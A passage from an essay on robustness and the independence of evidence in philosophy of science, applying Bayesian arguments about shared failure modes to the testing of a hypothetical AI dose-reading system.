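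Avery was right that genes are made of DNA. Calling evidence pseudorobust is therefore a criticism of the argument, and the conclusion may still be true. When several tests share a doubtful step, the claim they support has less evidence behind it than the same number of independent tests would provide.

### What the cases have in common

In each case the shared element came before the stage that the researchers varied. Modellers chose their assumptions before deriving anything, microscopists fixed their cells before looking at them, and Avery's group purified its substance before analysing it. Varying the later stage more could not reveal a fault in the earlier one. Similarly, if all three tests of the dose reader relied on the same faulty list of reference doses, varying the tests further would not reveal the fault.

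Wimsatt's formulas for chains and alternatives show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the purification misleads every analysis, and that each analysis otherwise has an independent 0.2 chance of misleading. With three analyses, the chance that all of them mislead is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.107.

With six analyses it is about 0.100, so doubling the number barely lowers it. Halving the risk in the purification while keeping three analyses would lower it to about 0.058.

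Disagreement among researchers did not prevent shared errors. Supporters and opponents of group selection built the same errors into their models. Microscopists who disagreed about whether mesosomes worked more like mitochondria or like machinery for dividing DNA mostly used the same fixatives. Avery's case is different because one group did the work and its critics immediately questioned the purification. People who doubt a conclusion have a reason to look for a source of error common to its supporting evidence, but they will overlook anything they take for granted themselves.

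Researchers found the shared elements in two ways. Wade and Nanninga each used a technique that did not rely on the shared element, got a different answer, and then looked for the reason. Avery's critics, who had no contrary experiment, went back through the procedure and asked what every result depended on. Reviewing a procedure this way takes less work than a new experiment, and evaluators can do it even when all their tests agree, but it yields only a suspicion of a shared error.

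A search for shared assumptions will always turn up something, since any two methods have some background theory in common. Stegenga and Menon argue that this is harmless when the shared theory is extremely well established. Two microscopes are not suspect just because both depend on wave optics. A shared assumption needs attention when it might well be false, as the assumption that Avery's sample was pure might have been.

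### Did robustness fail over mesosomes?

Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons about robustness from the mesosome. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it was a test case that robustness failed, because microscopists spent some fifteen years treating pictures from a variety of techniques as evidence for something that did not exist. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that robustness also explains how biologists corrected the error. On this reading, they accepted mesosomes while the more diverse body of evidence favoured them, and dropped them when the evidence against them became the more diverse.

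Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both the history and the standard. He thinks microbiologists used what he calls reliable process reasoning, which means they believed the results of whichever procedure they had most reason to trust. At first they trusted electron micrographs of fixed cells. They stopped trusting these micrographs because experiments showed that fixatives damage membranes, not because they counted how many techniques agreed. Weber, another philosopher, takes a similar view but sees no special form of reasoning, only an ordinary demonstration that the fixative causes mesosomes to appear.

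Culp's account has trouble with the 1970s, when some techniques showed mesosomes and others did not. Deciding which body of evidence was more robust would require a way to measure robustness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has produced one. In Higgins and Daneo-Moore's figures, thin sections, fractures of fixed cells and fractures of cells with glycerol all showed mesosomes in at least half the cells, so a simple count would have favoured a structure that was not there.

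Hudson therefore seems closer to the truth about how the dispute ended, but his general advice is more doubtful. In a later book, *Seeing Things*, he argues that scientists who have one method more reliable than the rest can ignore the others. Stegenga, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this treats reliability as all or nothing. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2 per cent, while ten large case-control studies, a method that many researchers trust less, find that it raises the risk by 1 per cent. A doctor who looked only at the trial would ignore relevant evidence.

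The mesosome case is also an objection to relying only on the most trusted method. In the 1960s, fixing and sectioning cells was the established technique. Freeze-fracturing was new and hard to interpret, and its inventors had misunderstood where a frozen membrane breaks. A microscopist who used only the established technique would have kept seeing mesosomes. It was also hard to judge a method's reliability separately from its results, because anyone who believed in mesosomes could treat their absence from unfixed cells as a defect of freeze-fracturing.

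Culp is right that it took a technique without the shared step to raise doubts about mesosomes. But counting how many techniques agreed could not resolve those doubts, as Hudson says. Experiments on the fixatives resolved them, because researchers could test whether osmium tetroxide damages membranes without first deciding whether mesosomes exist. Hudson's objection is damaging to anyone who only looks for agreement, but much less so to Wimsatt's full procedure, which also examines what the agreement depends on and why it breaks down.

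## Independence between tests, defined by probability

Thin sectioning and freeze-fracturing are very different techniques, but both gave microscopists misleading evidence about mesosomes when used on fixed cells. The techniques were independent in one sense but not in another. Writers on robustness have used "independent" in at least four senses, and not all of them justify extra confidence when tests agree.

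### Four definitions

Take two tests of the same robustness claim, such as tests A and B of the dose reader.

- They are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, methods or theories.
- They are unconditionally independent if a pass on one leaves the probability of a pass on the other unchanged.
- They are reliability independent if learning that one has misled us does not change the chance that the other has.
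- They are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, the result of one gives no further information about the result of the other.

Stegenga and Menon coined the term "ontic independence" for what many philosophers seem to have meant by independence. Ian Hacking, for example, trusted structures that show up under different kinds of microscope because the processes involved are "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". An evaluator can check for this kind of independence by examining the tests. The other definitions concern probabilities, which nobody can determine from a description of a test.

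Reliability independence comes from Wimsatt (1994). In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, he required different means of detection to have independent probabilities of failure. His rule for alternatives multiplies those probabilities together, so it depends on their independence. He warned against inferring this independence from physical independence, calling it "a further hypothesis which is sometimes false". His example is IQ testing, where the makers of newer tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with older tests. A newer test could therefore share an older test's mistakes even if the two had different questions. A new AI benchmark would have the same defect if its makers kept only the questions that ranked systems in the same order as an established benchmark.

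Reliability independence and conditional independence are easy to confuse, but they can come apart. Suppose half of all systems are robust, and that each test passes 90 per cent of the robust systems and 30 per cent of the others. A test misleads us if it fails a robust system or passes a non-robust one, so each test misleads us about 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are conditionally independent, both mislead us about

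0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.05

of the time. Once we learn that test A has misled us, the chance that test B has too is therefore 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, up from 0.2. The tests make more mistakes on non-robust systems, so a mistake by one suggests that the system is of the kind on which the other also does badly. Conditional independence is the more useful notion for weighing a pass, because a likelihood ratio already treats robust and non-robust systems separately.

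### Why passes should go together

Two good tests of the same claim should have related results. Unconditional independence is therefore not the ideal, since it means that the results are completely unrelated. Stegenga and Menon repeat an example about newspaper and radio reports of a baseball game. The reporters may work separately, but anyone who reads that the home team won will expect to hear the same on the radio, because both reports depend on what happened in the game.

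The dose reader's tests are also correlated overall if they are conditionally independent, but only because a system that passes test A is more likely to be robust. Of 1,000 systems, half of them robust, 450 robust ones and 150 others pass test A. Test B is passed by 90% of robust systems and 30% of the others. Conditional independence means that these rates are the same among systems that passed test A, so 405 of the 450 robust ones and 45 of the 150 others also pass test B. A system that has passed test A therefore has a 450 / 600 = 0.75 chance of passing test B, compared with 0.6 for a system picked at random.

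Tests this good cannot be unconditionally independent. Each test fails 50 of the 500 robust systems, so at least 400 robust systems must pass both. If the tests were unconditionally independent, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360 systems, robust or not, would pass both. Evaluators who find no correlation between the results of two tests should suspect that at least one test has little to do with robustness.

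Orzack and Sober made a similar observation about Levins's models. If the biological assumption that the models share produces the result in one model, it will probably produce it in the next. They took this as a reason to doubt that the models are independent. But it shows at most that the models are not unconditionally independent, and Levins did not need unconditional independence.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

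Conditional independence matters because it allows evaluators to multiply likelihood ratios. Let *H* mean that the claim is true, and let *A* and *B* mean that the system passes test A and test B. Conditional independence then consists of two equations, one for robust systems and one for non-robust systems:

P(*A* and *B* | *H*) = P(*A* | *H*) × P(*B* | *H*)

P(*A* and *B* | not *H*) = P(*A* | not *H*) × P(*B* | not *H*).

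The likelihood ratio for passing both tests is P(*A* and *B* | *H*) divided by P(*A* and *B* | not *H*). Dividing one equation by the other shows that it equals

[P(*A* | *H*) / P(*A* | not *H*)] × [P(*B* | *H*) / P(*B* | not *H*)],

which is the ratio for test A multiplied by the ratio for test B. If both ratios are greater than 1, their product is greater than either of them, so two passes support the claim more than one. Stegenga and Menon also prove this without using likelihood ratios as the measure of support. Whenever two results each make a claim more probable and both equations hold, the results together make it more probable than either does alone.

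For the dose reader, a pass on each of tests A, B and C has a ratio of 3. If the tests are conditionally independent, three passes together have a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Even odds become 27 to 1, so the claim's probability rises from 0.5 to 27 / 28, or about 0.96. A starting probability of 0.1 would rise to 0.75. A weak test adds little even when it is independent. If the evaluators replaced test C with machine-written notes whose ratio was 1.125, the three passes would have a ratio of about 10 and the probability would be 0.91, up from 0.90 with tests A and B alone.

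Stegenga and Menon think this result is weaker than many philosophers have assumed. Agreement among very different methods is supposed to give a hypothesis special support, because such agreement would be a miracle if the hypothesis were false. The mathematics guarantees only that the hypothesis becomes more probable, and it may still be improbable. For example, three passes would raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.026.

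### Which equation a shared failure mode breaks

The equation for robust systems can fail with little effect on the strength of the evidence. Perhaps a few robust systems write "0.5 mg" as "500 micrograms", and the marking programs for tests A and B both count this as an error. The two tests then fail some of the same robust systems, so more than 81 per cent of robust systems pass both. Two passes become slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of at most 0.9 / 0.09 = 10 instead of 9.

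A shared failure mode is a single cause that can make several tests give false passes together, so the equation no longer holds for non-robust systems. For example, a system trained on the notes from both tests may pass both without being robust. More than 9 per cent of non-robust systems will then pass both, so two passes are weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would indicate. If all three tests gave false passes to exactly the same systems, three passes would have a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 27.

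Stegenga and Menon explain the condition with a diagram in which arrows run from the hypothesis to its consequences and from there to the evidence. In the simplest case, the pieces of evidence are connected only through the hypothesis, so once we know whether it is true, we can learn nothing more about one piece from another. A doubtful assumption behind both pieces adds a second connection, which remains even when we know whether the hypothesis is true. For the dose reader, a shared list of reference doses would add such a connection if nobody had checked the list.

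The equation can also fail when the tests have no particular flaw in common. Non-robust systems differ in how bad they are. Say that half of them are nearly good enough and pass each test with probability 0.5, while the other half are poor and pass with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3. But even if the tests are independent within each half, the proportion of non-robust systems that pass all three is

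0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.063,

which is more than twice the 0.027 that multiplication predicts. The ratio for three passes drops from 27 to about 12. Because a false hypothesis usually leaves several other explanations open, Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, doubts that this equation holds in typical scientific cases, and Stegenga and Menon find the argument compelling.

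Conditional independence is sufficient for agreement to add support, but it is not necessary, since 12 is still much more than 3. If the non-robust systems that passed test A tended to fail test B, two passes would give even stronger support than multiplication implies.

### A murder in La Jolla

The methods in the mesosome and Avery cases shared a doubtful step, but agreement can also mislead when methods share no such step. Stegenga and Menon invented a murder case to show this, so evaluators need to do more than choose tests with nothing in common.

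A detective has 200 suspects, half of whom live in La Jolla. The detective finds a blond hair at the scene that must be the murderer's, and some of the murderer's blood, which is type A. The methods for analysing hair and blood share no substantive assumptions, so the two pieces of evidence are ontically independent. The figures are as follows.

| Suspects | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
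| Blond with type A blood | 20 | 40 |
| Blond with another blood type | 40 | 0 |
| Not blond, with type A blood | 40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 60 |

Of the 100 blond suspects, 60 are from La Jolla, so the blond hair alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. The type A blood alone also raises it to 0.6. But of the 60 suspects who are both blond and type A, only 20 are from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability from 0.5 to 1/3.

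Multiplying the likelihood ratios would have given 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and a probability of about 0.69. Neither equation holds here, because under conditional independence there would be about 36 blond, type A suspects in La Jolla and 16 elsewhere, but the actual numbers are 20 and 40.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest such cases are common. To explain the pattern, they imagine a gang in La Jolla that selects its members by hair colour and blood type. The numbers are as extreme as they could be. If 60 of 100 people are blond and 60 have type A blood, at least 20 must have both traits. If only 40 have each trait, at most 40 can have both.

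The same worst case is much milder for the dose reader's tests. At least 80 per cent of robust systems must pass both test A and test B, and at most 30 per cent of non-robust systems can. The ratio for two passes is therefore at least 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.73. A single pass raises it slightly more, to 0.75, but two passes could never count against the claim. A reversal like the one in La Jolla requires weaker evidence, so hidden dependence is a greater risk for evaluators who rely on many weak tests than for those who rely on a few strong ones.

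Stegenga and Menon's other main example involves two drugs that each help patients with a certain illness but together form a lethal toxin. A nurse reports that the patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports the other. Either report alone is good news. Something similar could happen if evaluators judged a system by its components as well as by its test results. Suppose two add-ons for the dose reader each convert micrograms to milligrams by dividing by 1,000. Either would fix a problem with units, but with both installed, the doses come out a thousand times too small. Evaluators who read a document describing one add-on would have reason for confidence, but if they also read a document describing the other, they would have reason for alarm.

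Stegenga and Menon respond to the objection that the reports about the drugs are not independent because the drugs interact. They reply that this objection changes the meaning of ontic independence. Hacking could say that two microscopes work differently without mentioning any hypothesis, but the drugs' interaction matters only because the question is whether the patient will live. If judging independence requires knowing how the evidence bears on a particular hypothesis, ontic independence has become closer to conditional independence.

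### Repeating one test or adding another

Evaluators with a limited budget may have to choose between repeating a test and running a different one. Bovens and Hartmann found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the different test is not always more informative.

In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable instrument gives random reports, which are positive with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true. In a slightly simplified version of the model, two positive reports from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of

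[*r* + *a*²(1 − *r*)] / [*a*²(1 − *r*)],

because if the hypothesis is false, only an unreliable instrument can give two positive reports. Two instruments that are reliable independently of each other give

{[*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)] / [*a*(1 − *r*)]}².

Which of these is larger depends on *r* and *a*, as two sets of values show.

| *r* | *a* | One positive report | Two from the same instrument | One from each of two instruments |
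|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 5.06 |

When *r* and *a* are both 0.2, using one instrument twice is better than using two instruments. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4 per cent of the time, so two positive reports from the same instrument are strong evidence that it is reliable. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, these reports raise the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.2 to 0.76. With one positive report from each of two instruments, that probability rises only to 0.46 for either one. In general, using one instrument twice is better when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 0.5, which requires an instrument that is probably unreliable and that seldom gives positive reports when it is.

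In Bovens and Hartmann's model, repeating a procedure is informative only because an unreliable one would sometimes give one answer and sometimes another. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave this way. If an economist uses a computer to calculate the same correlation twice, the answers will match whether or not the correlation is good evidence.

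Claveau also discusses the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error, so an identical rerun with the same result would have convinced almost no one. A test by another group, ICARUS, could provide stronger evidence because it used a separate detector, although it was only partly independent because it used the same neutrino beam from CERN. The official explanation of the anomaly was a defect on OPERA's side.

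Claveau therefore changes one assumption and treats an unreliable source as biased, meaning that it either always gives positive reports, with probability *a*, or always gives negative ones. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, because it must match the first. In the table, the ratios for repeating one instrument would fall to 3 and 2.25, while those for two instruments would stay at 9 and 5.06. Independent sources are now better for every value of *r* and *a*, as long as they have some chance of being reliable.

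AI tests can be unreliable through randomness or bias. A model judge that gives different verdicts on the same answer is close to Bovens and Hartmann's random instrument, and running it again would expose the problem. Contamination, shortcuts and wrong reference answers are biases in Claveau's sense. They would produce the same false pass each time, so evaluators worried about them should pay for a different test rather than repeat the same one.

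Claveau did find exceptions for sources that are only partly independent. More independence could then reduce the support for a hypothesis, but only under one measure of partial independence and only if each source was at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Few evaluators would combine tests they trusted so little.

### One judge for several tests

A more worrying exception arises when different tests share a judge. Bovens and Hartmann noticed that if a single doubtful instrument confirms two different predictions of a hypothesis, the second confirmation can make the hypothesis less probable. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this kind of problem can also arise when sources are biased rather than reporting at random. Checking two different predictions can then give less support than checking one prediction twice, even if the sources are probably reliable.

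Their formulas also apply to a model judge that marks two different tests. In this example, the judge is 90 per cent likely to be reliable, and otherwise equally likely to pass everything or fail everything. Both tests are very hard, so 30 per cent of robust systems and 5 per cent of other systems deserve to pass each one. One pass raises the probability that a system is robust from 0.5 to 0.77. A pass on the second test lowers it to 0.71.

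This happens because even a robust system would deserve to pass both tests only 9 per cent of the time. A judge that passes everything therefore becomes a serious alternative explanation, and the probability of such a judge rises from 0.05 to 0.24 after one pass and 0.55 after two. The problem disappears if the tests are easier for robust systems. With the dose reader's usual rates of 90 and 30 per cent, the second pass raises the probability that the system is robust from 0.73 to 0.86. Evaluators could also detect such a judge by giving it some answers that they know to be wrong.

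Claveau and Grenier conclude that the value of varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". They found exceptions both for different predictions and for sources that are only partly independent. But they also found that sources with wholly independent reliability always gave more support than sources with wholly shared reliability. For the dose reader, it is therefore safer to add a second judge that is unreliable for entirely unrelated reasons than to add a second test marked by the first judge.

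### Whether evaluators can know that tests are independent

To multiply likelihood ratios, evaluators need to know that both equations hold, at least approximately. Stegenga and Menon consider this requirement demanding and are unsure how often experimenters can meet it. Wimsatt likewise thought that failures of independence are "often well hidden". Using different notes, writers and marking programs makes a shared failure mode less likely, but evaluators still don't know the probabilities.

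Evaluators could check for conditional independence directly by running both tests on systems already known not to be robust. If 6 of 20 such systems pass test A and 6 pass test B, about 2 should pass both if the tests are conditionally independent. Suppose 3 do. Taken at face value, this means that 15 per cent of non-robust systems pass both tests, rather than 9 per cent, and that the likelihood ratio for two passes is 5.4 rather than 9. But independent tests would produce an overlap of 3 or more about 23 per cent of the time, so the evaluators cannot tell which ratio is right.

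Testing more systems would help with the statistics, but the results might not hold for newer systems. If developers trained all 20 systems before anyone published test A, none of those systems can have memorised its notes. The tests could look independent on these older systems and still give false passes together on a new one trained on the notes from both.

If evaluators do not know how the tests' errors are related, they can rely only on the worst case. At least 70 per cent of robust systems pass all three of the dose reader's tests, and at most 30 per cent of non-robust systems do. The probability that a system passing all three is robust could therefore be as low as 0.70, compared with 0.96 if the tests are conditionally independent.

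## Diversity as ruling out rival explanations

Passing several tests can be convincing even when the tests are far from independent. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that this is normal in science. On this account, a new test supports a hypothesis by ruling out another explanation of the earlier results, even if it resembles the earlier tests in almost every other respect. Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid.

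### Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown put pollen from the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* in water and saw through a microscope that the grains kept moving. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then suspected the grains themselves, which were unusually large and cylindrical, but pollen of other shapes moved too. Other plant matter also moved, which ruled out a sexual drive in pollen. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, moved as well, which ruled out a vital force in living things.

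Over the following decades, other researchers changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles. The motion continued, though it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. In 1905 Albert Einstein attributed it to the movement of the liquid's molecules. Jean Perrin later cited the long series of experiments as evidence that the motion came from inside the liquid.

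These experiments shared most of their possible errors. The experiments on pollen and on minerals suspended the particles in the same liquid and in the same way. If either the liquid or the method had caused the motion, both experiments would have been misleading, so a reason to distrust one was a reason to distrust the other. They were therefore not reliability independent. They were not conditionally independent either, because if the motion had come from a vital force in pollen, seeing one kind of pollen move would have made it much more likely that the next kind would too.

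Wimsatt asked only for partial independence, but Schupbach thinks this weaker requirement does not help. Some of Perrin's experiments were far from independent, and it is not clear that less closely related experiments would have made a better case. Some experiments also strengthened the case more than others. After ten kinds of pollen had moved, an eleventh would have added very little, whereas the first mineral added a lot.

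### What a new test has to do

According to Schupbach, each useful experiment ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. The second kind of pollen ruled out the shape of the *Clarkia* grains as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force. An eleventh kind of pollen would have ruled out hardly anything. Schupbach says the idea was inspired by the philosopher Paul Horwich, who proposed an account of varied evidence based on elimination in 1982.

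A set of tests is diverse in this sense if someone can arrange them in a sequence in which each new test rules out at least one rival that was still open. Whether two tests are diverse therefore depends on the hypothesis and its rivals, and nobody can tell just by comparing the tests. Schupbach gives five conditions for a successful step in the sequence:

1. Past detections: one or more tests have already given the same result.
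2. Success: the hypothesis explains those results, but so does a rival.
3. Competition: the hypothesis and the rival cannot both be true, or else accepting the rival would leave the hypothesis with nothing to explain.
4. Discrimination: there is a further test for which the hypothesis strongly explains getting the same result again, and the rival strongly explains not getting it.
5. New detection: the further test does give the same result.

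The competition condition has two parts because many rival explanations are compatible with each other. Living matter could contain a vital force even if molecules also push particles around. But either would be enough to explain why pollen moves, so its movement gives no reason to believe in both.

### Measuring explanatory power

To make "explains" and "strongly explains" precise, Schupbach uses a formula from an earlier paper. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, treat an explanation as powerful to the extent that it makes a fact less surprising. Their measure is

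*ε*(*e*, *h*) = [P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)].

Here *e* is the fact to be explained and *h* is the proposed explanation. P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of *h* if *e* is true, and P(*h* | not *e*) is its probability if *e* is false. The value *ε* is 1 if *h* makes *e* certain, 0 if *h* makes no difference to *e*, and −1 if *h* rules *e* out. In Schupbach's conditions, a hypothesis explains a result if *ε* is above 0 and strongly explains it if *ε* is close to 1.

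Schupbach and Sprenger list seven conditions that a measure of explanatory power should meet, and prove that only this formula meets them all. They also compare it with an older measure from the statistician I. J. Good. Einstein's theory gets a lower score on their measure for explaining Brownian motion together with the mating season of the American green tree frog than for explaining Brownian motion alone, while Good's measure gives the same score in both cases. The formula measures only how strong an explanation is, and cannot determine whether something is an explanation. For example, a high score on another benchmark might make the dose reader's pass on test A less surprising, but it would not explain the pass.

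Suppose again that 1,000 systems take test A, the public benchmark with typing errors, and that 450 of the 500 robust systems pass, along with 150 of the 500 others. Of those 150, suppose that 90 pass because they have memorised the notes and 60 for other reasons, and that no system that memorised the notes fails. A system is robust with probability 0.75 if it passes and 0.125 if it fails, so the power of robustness to explain a pass is

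(0.75 − 0.125) / (0.75 + 0.125) ≈ 0.71.

For memorisation without robustness, the two probabilities are 0.15 and 0, so its explanatory power is 1, the maximum. But explanatory power doesn't measure how likely an explanation is to be true, and a system that passes is five times as likely to be robust as to have memorised without being robust.

The evaluators now change only the doses in the public notes and retest the 600 systems that passed. A system that had memorised the notes would tend to give the old doses. Suppose the results are as follows.

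| Systems that passed test A | Pass with new doses | Fail with new doses |
|---|---|---|
| 450 robust | 440 | 10 |
| 90 not robust, memorised the notes | 5 | 85 |
| 60 not robust, passed for other reasons | 55 | 5 |
| 600 in total | 500 | 100 |

Of the 500 systems that pass both tests, 440 are robust, so the second pass raises the probability that a system is robust from 0.75 to 0.88. Among systems that have passed test A, memorisation has an explanatory power of 0.98 for failing the second test, and robustness has an explanatory power of (0.88 − 0.10) / (0.88 + 0.10), or about 0.80, for passing it.

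Schupbach proves that a successful step always supports a hypothesis over an incompatible rival, but the proof assumes that both these powers are close to 1, which 0.80 arguably is not. The claim gains support here anyway, so the assumption simplifies the proof but is stricter than necessary. Lehtinen objects that the assumption also limits the proof to trivial cases in modelling, because modellers who are nearly certain that a result will survive the next change must already think the change is irrelevant. This seems too strong, because modellers need to be nearly certain only that the result will survive if the hypothesis is true, and they may well doubt the hypothesis. In the example, 98 per cent of the robust systems pass the second test, but the evaluators should expect only 83 per cent of all 600 to pass.

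A hypothesis gains more from ruling out a rival that was plausible at the outset and fitted the earlier results well. If only 10 of the 150 non-robust systems had memorised the notes and 140 had passed for other reasons, with the same pass rates as in the table, the second pass would have raised the probability of the claim only from 0.75 to about 0.77. Evaluators should therefore start with the rival they find most credible. When the hypothesis and the rival are compatible, ruling out the rival also rules out some ways for the hypothesis to be true, so the hypothesis does not automatically gain. Schupbach argues that it typically will, because the rival was preventing the earlier results from supporting it.

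### Rivals for the dose reader

Suppose the dose reader has passed test A, in which all the notes came from one hospital. The system might have passed because it is robust, but there are at least four other explanations. A robust system would stay within its limit on every test in the second column.

| Rival explanation | Test that could rule it out | Result if the rival were true | Test that would leave it standing |
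|---|---|---|---|
| The system memorised the notes | The same notes with different doses | It would often give the old doses | The same notes with a few more typing errors |
| It learned one hospital's layout | The same notes in other hospitals' layouts | It would misread more doses when their position changed | More notes from the same hospital |
| The typing errors were too mild | The same notes with typing errors as bad as the worst in real notes | It would misread more doses as the typing got worse | New notes with equally mild typing errors |
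| The scorer was lenient | The same answers, marked by clinicians | Many answers marked correct would be wrong | Any new test with the same scorer |

Every test in the second column is nearly identical to test A, and the test for a lenient scorer does not involve running the system again. Each can still rule out a rival explanation that a larger and more varied set of notes might not, even though the tests would be poor additions by the usual standards of independence because they reuse the same notes or the same answers.

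Two very different tests can both fail to rule out the same rival explanation. Test C, with its misleading notes, has different writers from test A and is difficult for a different reason. But if the same program marks both tests and ignores units, a system that confuses micrograms with milligrams could pass both, so passing both would do nothing to rule out lenient scoring. Changing the doses in test A, by contrast, produces a second test with nearly the same text, and passing both versions is strong evidence against memorisation.

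The mesosome experiments followed the same pattern. Two very different techniques both showed mesosomes in fixed cells, so slicing was unlikely to have created them, but the fixative still could have. Using one technique twice and changing only the fixative gave researchers reason to suspect the fixative.

Evaluators can also rule out several rival explanations with one test. Test B uses notes from hospitals absent from the training data, so a pass counts against both memorisation and dependence on one layout. One test takes less work than two, but if the system failed, the evaluators would not know which explanation was right. A test that differs from another in many ways can also be harder in one respect and easier in another. If the notes in test B had unfamiliar layouts but almost no typing errors, a system could pass tests A and B and still fail on badly typed notes in an unfamiliar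 layout.

### Whether independence still matters

Stegenga and Menon argue, against Schupbach, that conditional independence is a good definition of one kind of independent evidence. In their view, Schupbach shows only that one part of their definition, the equation for false hypotheses, is not enough by itself, and they never said that it was.

This is correct but does not answer the main objection, that the equation for false hypotheses often fails. When it fails, their proof that agreement adds support does not apply, however good the definition. The proof still holds wherever all its conditions are met. Stegenga and Menon do not assess Schupbach's own account.

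The two approaches are compatible, because a second pass has a likelihood ratio whether or not the tests are independent. Counting only systems that passed the first test, the ratio is the share of robust systems that pass the second divided by the share of non-robust systems that do. In the example with changed doses, 440 of 450 robust systems and 60 of 150 non-robust systems pass the second test, which gives a ratio of about 2.4 and raises the odds from 3 to 1 to about 7.3 to 1. Schupbach's advice amounts to choosing a second test that will fail as many as possible of the non-robust systems that passed the first.

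### Harris on models

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits the experiments on Brownian motion but argues that it fails for an important class of models. Moving molecules can explain why a particle moves under a microscope. But suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that an intervention will eradicate the disease. Even if the intervention would work, that fact alone cannot explain their predictions. The explanation must add that the models are adequate for this purpose, and not by luck. Similarly, a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works.

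This causes trouble when the models make incompatible assumptions. Take two climate models that represent clouds in conflicting ways but agree that the climate is fairly sensitive to carbon dioxide. Harris distinguishes three states of mind that a scientist could be in:

- The scientist thinks that at most one of the models can be adequate. Then it is impossible that both are, and this cannot be the explanation of their agreement.
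- The scientist thinks that both can be adequate because the treatment of clouds makes no difference to the result. Then the models were bound to agree, and no rival predicts that they would disagree.
- The scientist does not know whether the treatment of clouds matters. Harris argues that Schupbach's conditions must fail here too, since they fail in both of the other cases.

The argument about the undecided scientist is doubtful. A scientist who does not know whether clouds matter can give some probability to the explanation that both models are adequate, and some to the rival explanation that the first model's clouds produced its result. These are the two live explanations Schupbach's conditions require, and the second model's agreement counts against the rival. This is also the situation in which Lehtinen thinks agreement among models is most informative.

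Harris's argument is stronger when it concerns scientists who have already made up their minds. Harris also gives an example in which agreement is useful even though it can't be explained by every source being reliable. An investigator questions the people in a room, knowing that exactly one of them witnessed a murder. One after another, they name the same suspect, with no sign of collusion. As more of them agree, it becomes more likely that the witness is among those who have spoken, and so that the suspect is guilty. Agreement can therefore support a conclusion in ways other than ruling out rivals as Schupbach describes.

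Most of the dose reader's tests are experiments on the system itself, so Harris's criticism affects only the tests on machine-written notes, which may not be realistic. Suppose one language model writes notes with almost no abbreviations and another abbreviates nearly everything. The two sets cannot both be realistic for the same hospital. If the dose reader passes on both, the result is still reassuring, for the same reason as the witnesses' agreement, provided one of the sets is close to what the hospital's staff write. Harris warns that this kind of reasoning depends on how well the models sample the plausible possibilities.

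### Rivals nobody has thought of

Evaluators can design a test to rule out a particular rival explanation only if someone has thought of that explanation. The history of Brownian motion shows how long that can take. Brown ruled out one explanation after another, but almost eighty years passed before Einstein published the one physicists came to accept. Anyone who had accepted the best remaining explanation before then could easily have been wrong.

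Schupbach's proof for incompatible rivals puts every possibility other than the hypothesis and the rival under test into a catch-all, which includes explanations nobody has considered. Ruling out the rival raises the probability of the hypothesis whatever the catch-all contains, so each step helps even if unconceived rivals remain. Lehtinen similarly argues that modelers can learn something by showing that one false assumption is irrelevant, even if they cannot list all the others.

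Of the 500 systems that passed both test A and the version with changed doses, 440 were robust, 5 had passed by memorisation, and 55 were not robust but had passed for other reasons. More tests against memorisation could rule out only the 5, so they could not raise the probability of the claim above 440 / 495, or about 0.89. Tests for layout, mild typing errors and lenient scoring would raise it further if those were the reasons the 55 had passed. In a real evaluation, nobody would know how many systems had passed for a reason missing from the list of rival explanations, so working through the list cannot by itself justify a figure such as 0.99.

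This is a good reason to include some tests that differ from the others in many ways, even when they aren't needed to rule out a known rival explanation. Real notes from a new hospital, for example, have different abbreviations, forms and phrasing. Suppose the staff at the first hospital always wrote the dose before the name of the drug, and the system had come to depend on that order without anyone noticing. The four tests in the table might all miss this problem, but notes from a hospital with the opposite habit would probably expose it.

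## How much tests are worth when their errors are correlated

Several passes could share an explanation that nobody has thought of. Suppose all the test writers took their notes from the same archive, and the developers had unknowingly trained the dose reader on it. Every test could then give a false pass, and so could any further test drawn from that archive. A simple calculation shows how much such a flaw reduces the value of the tests.

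### A flaw common to every test

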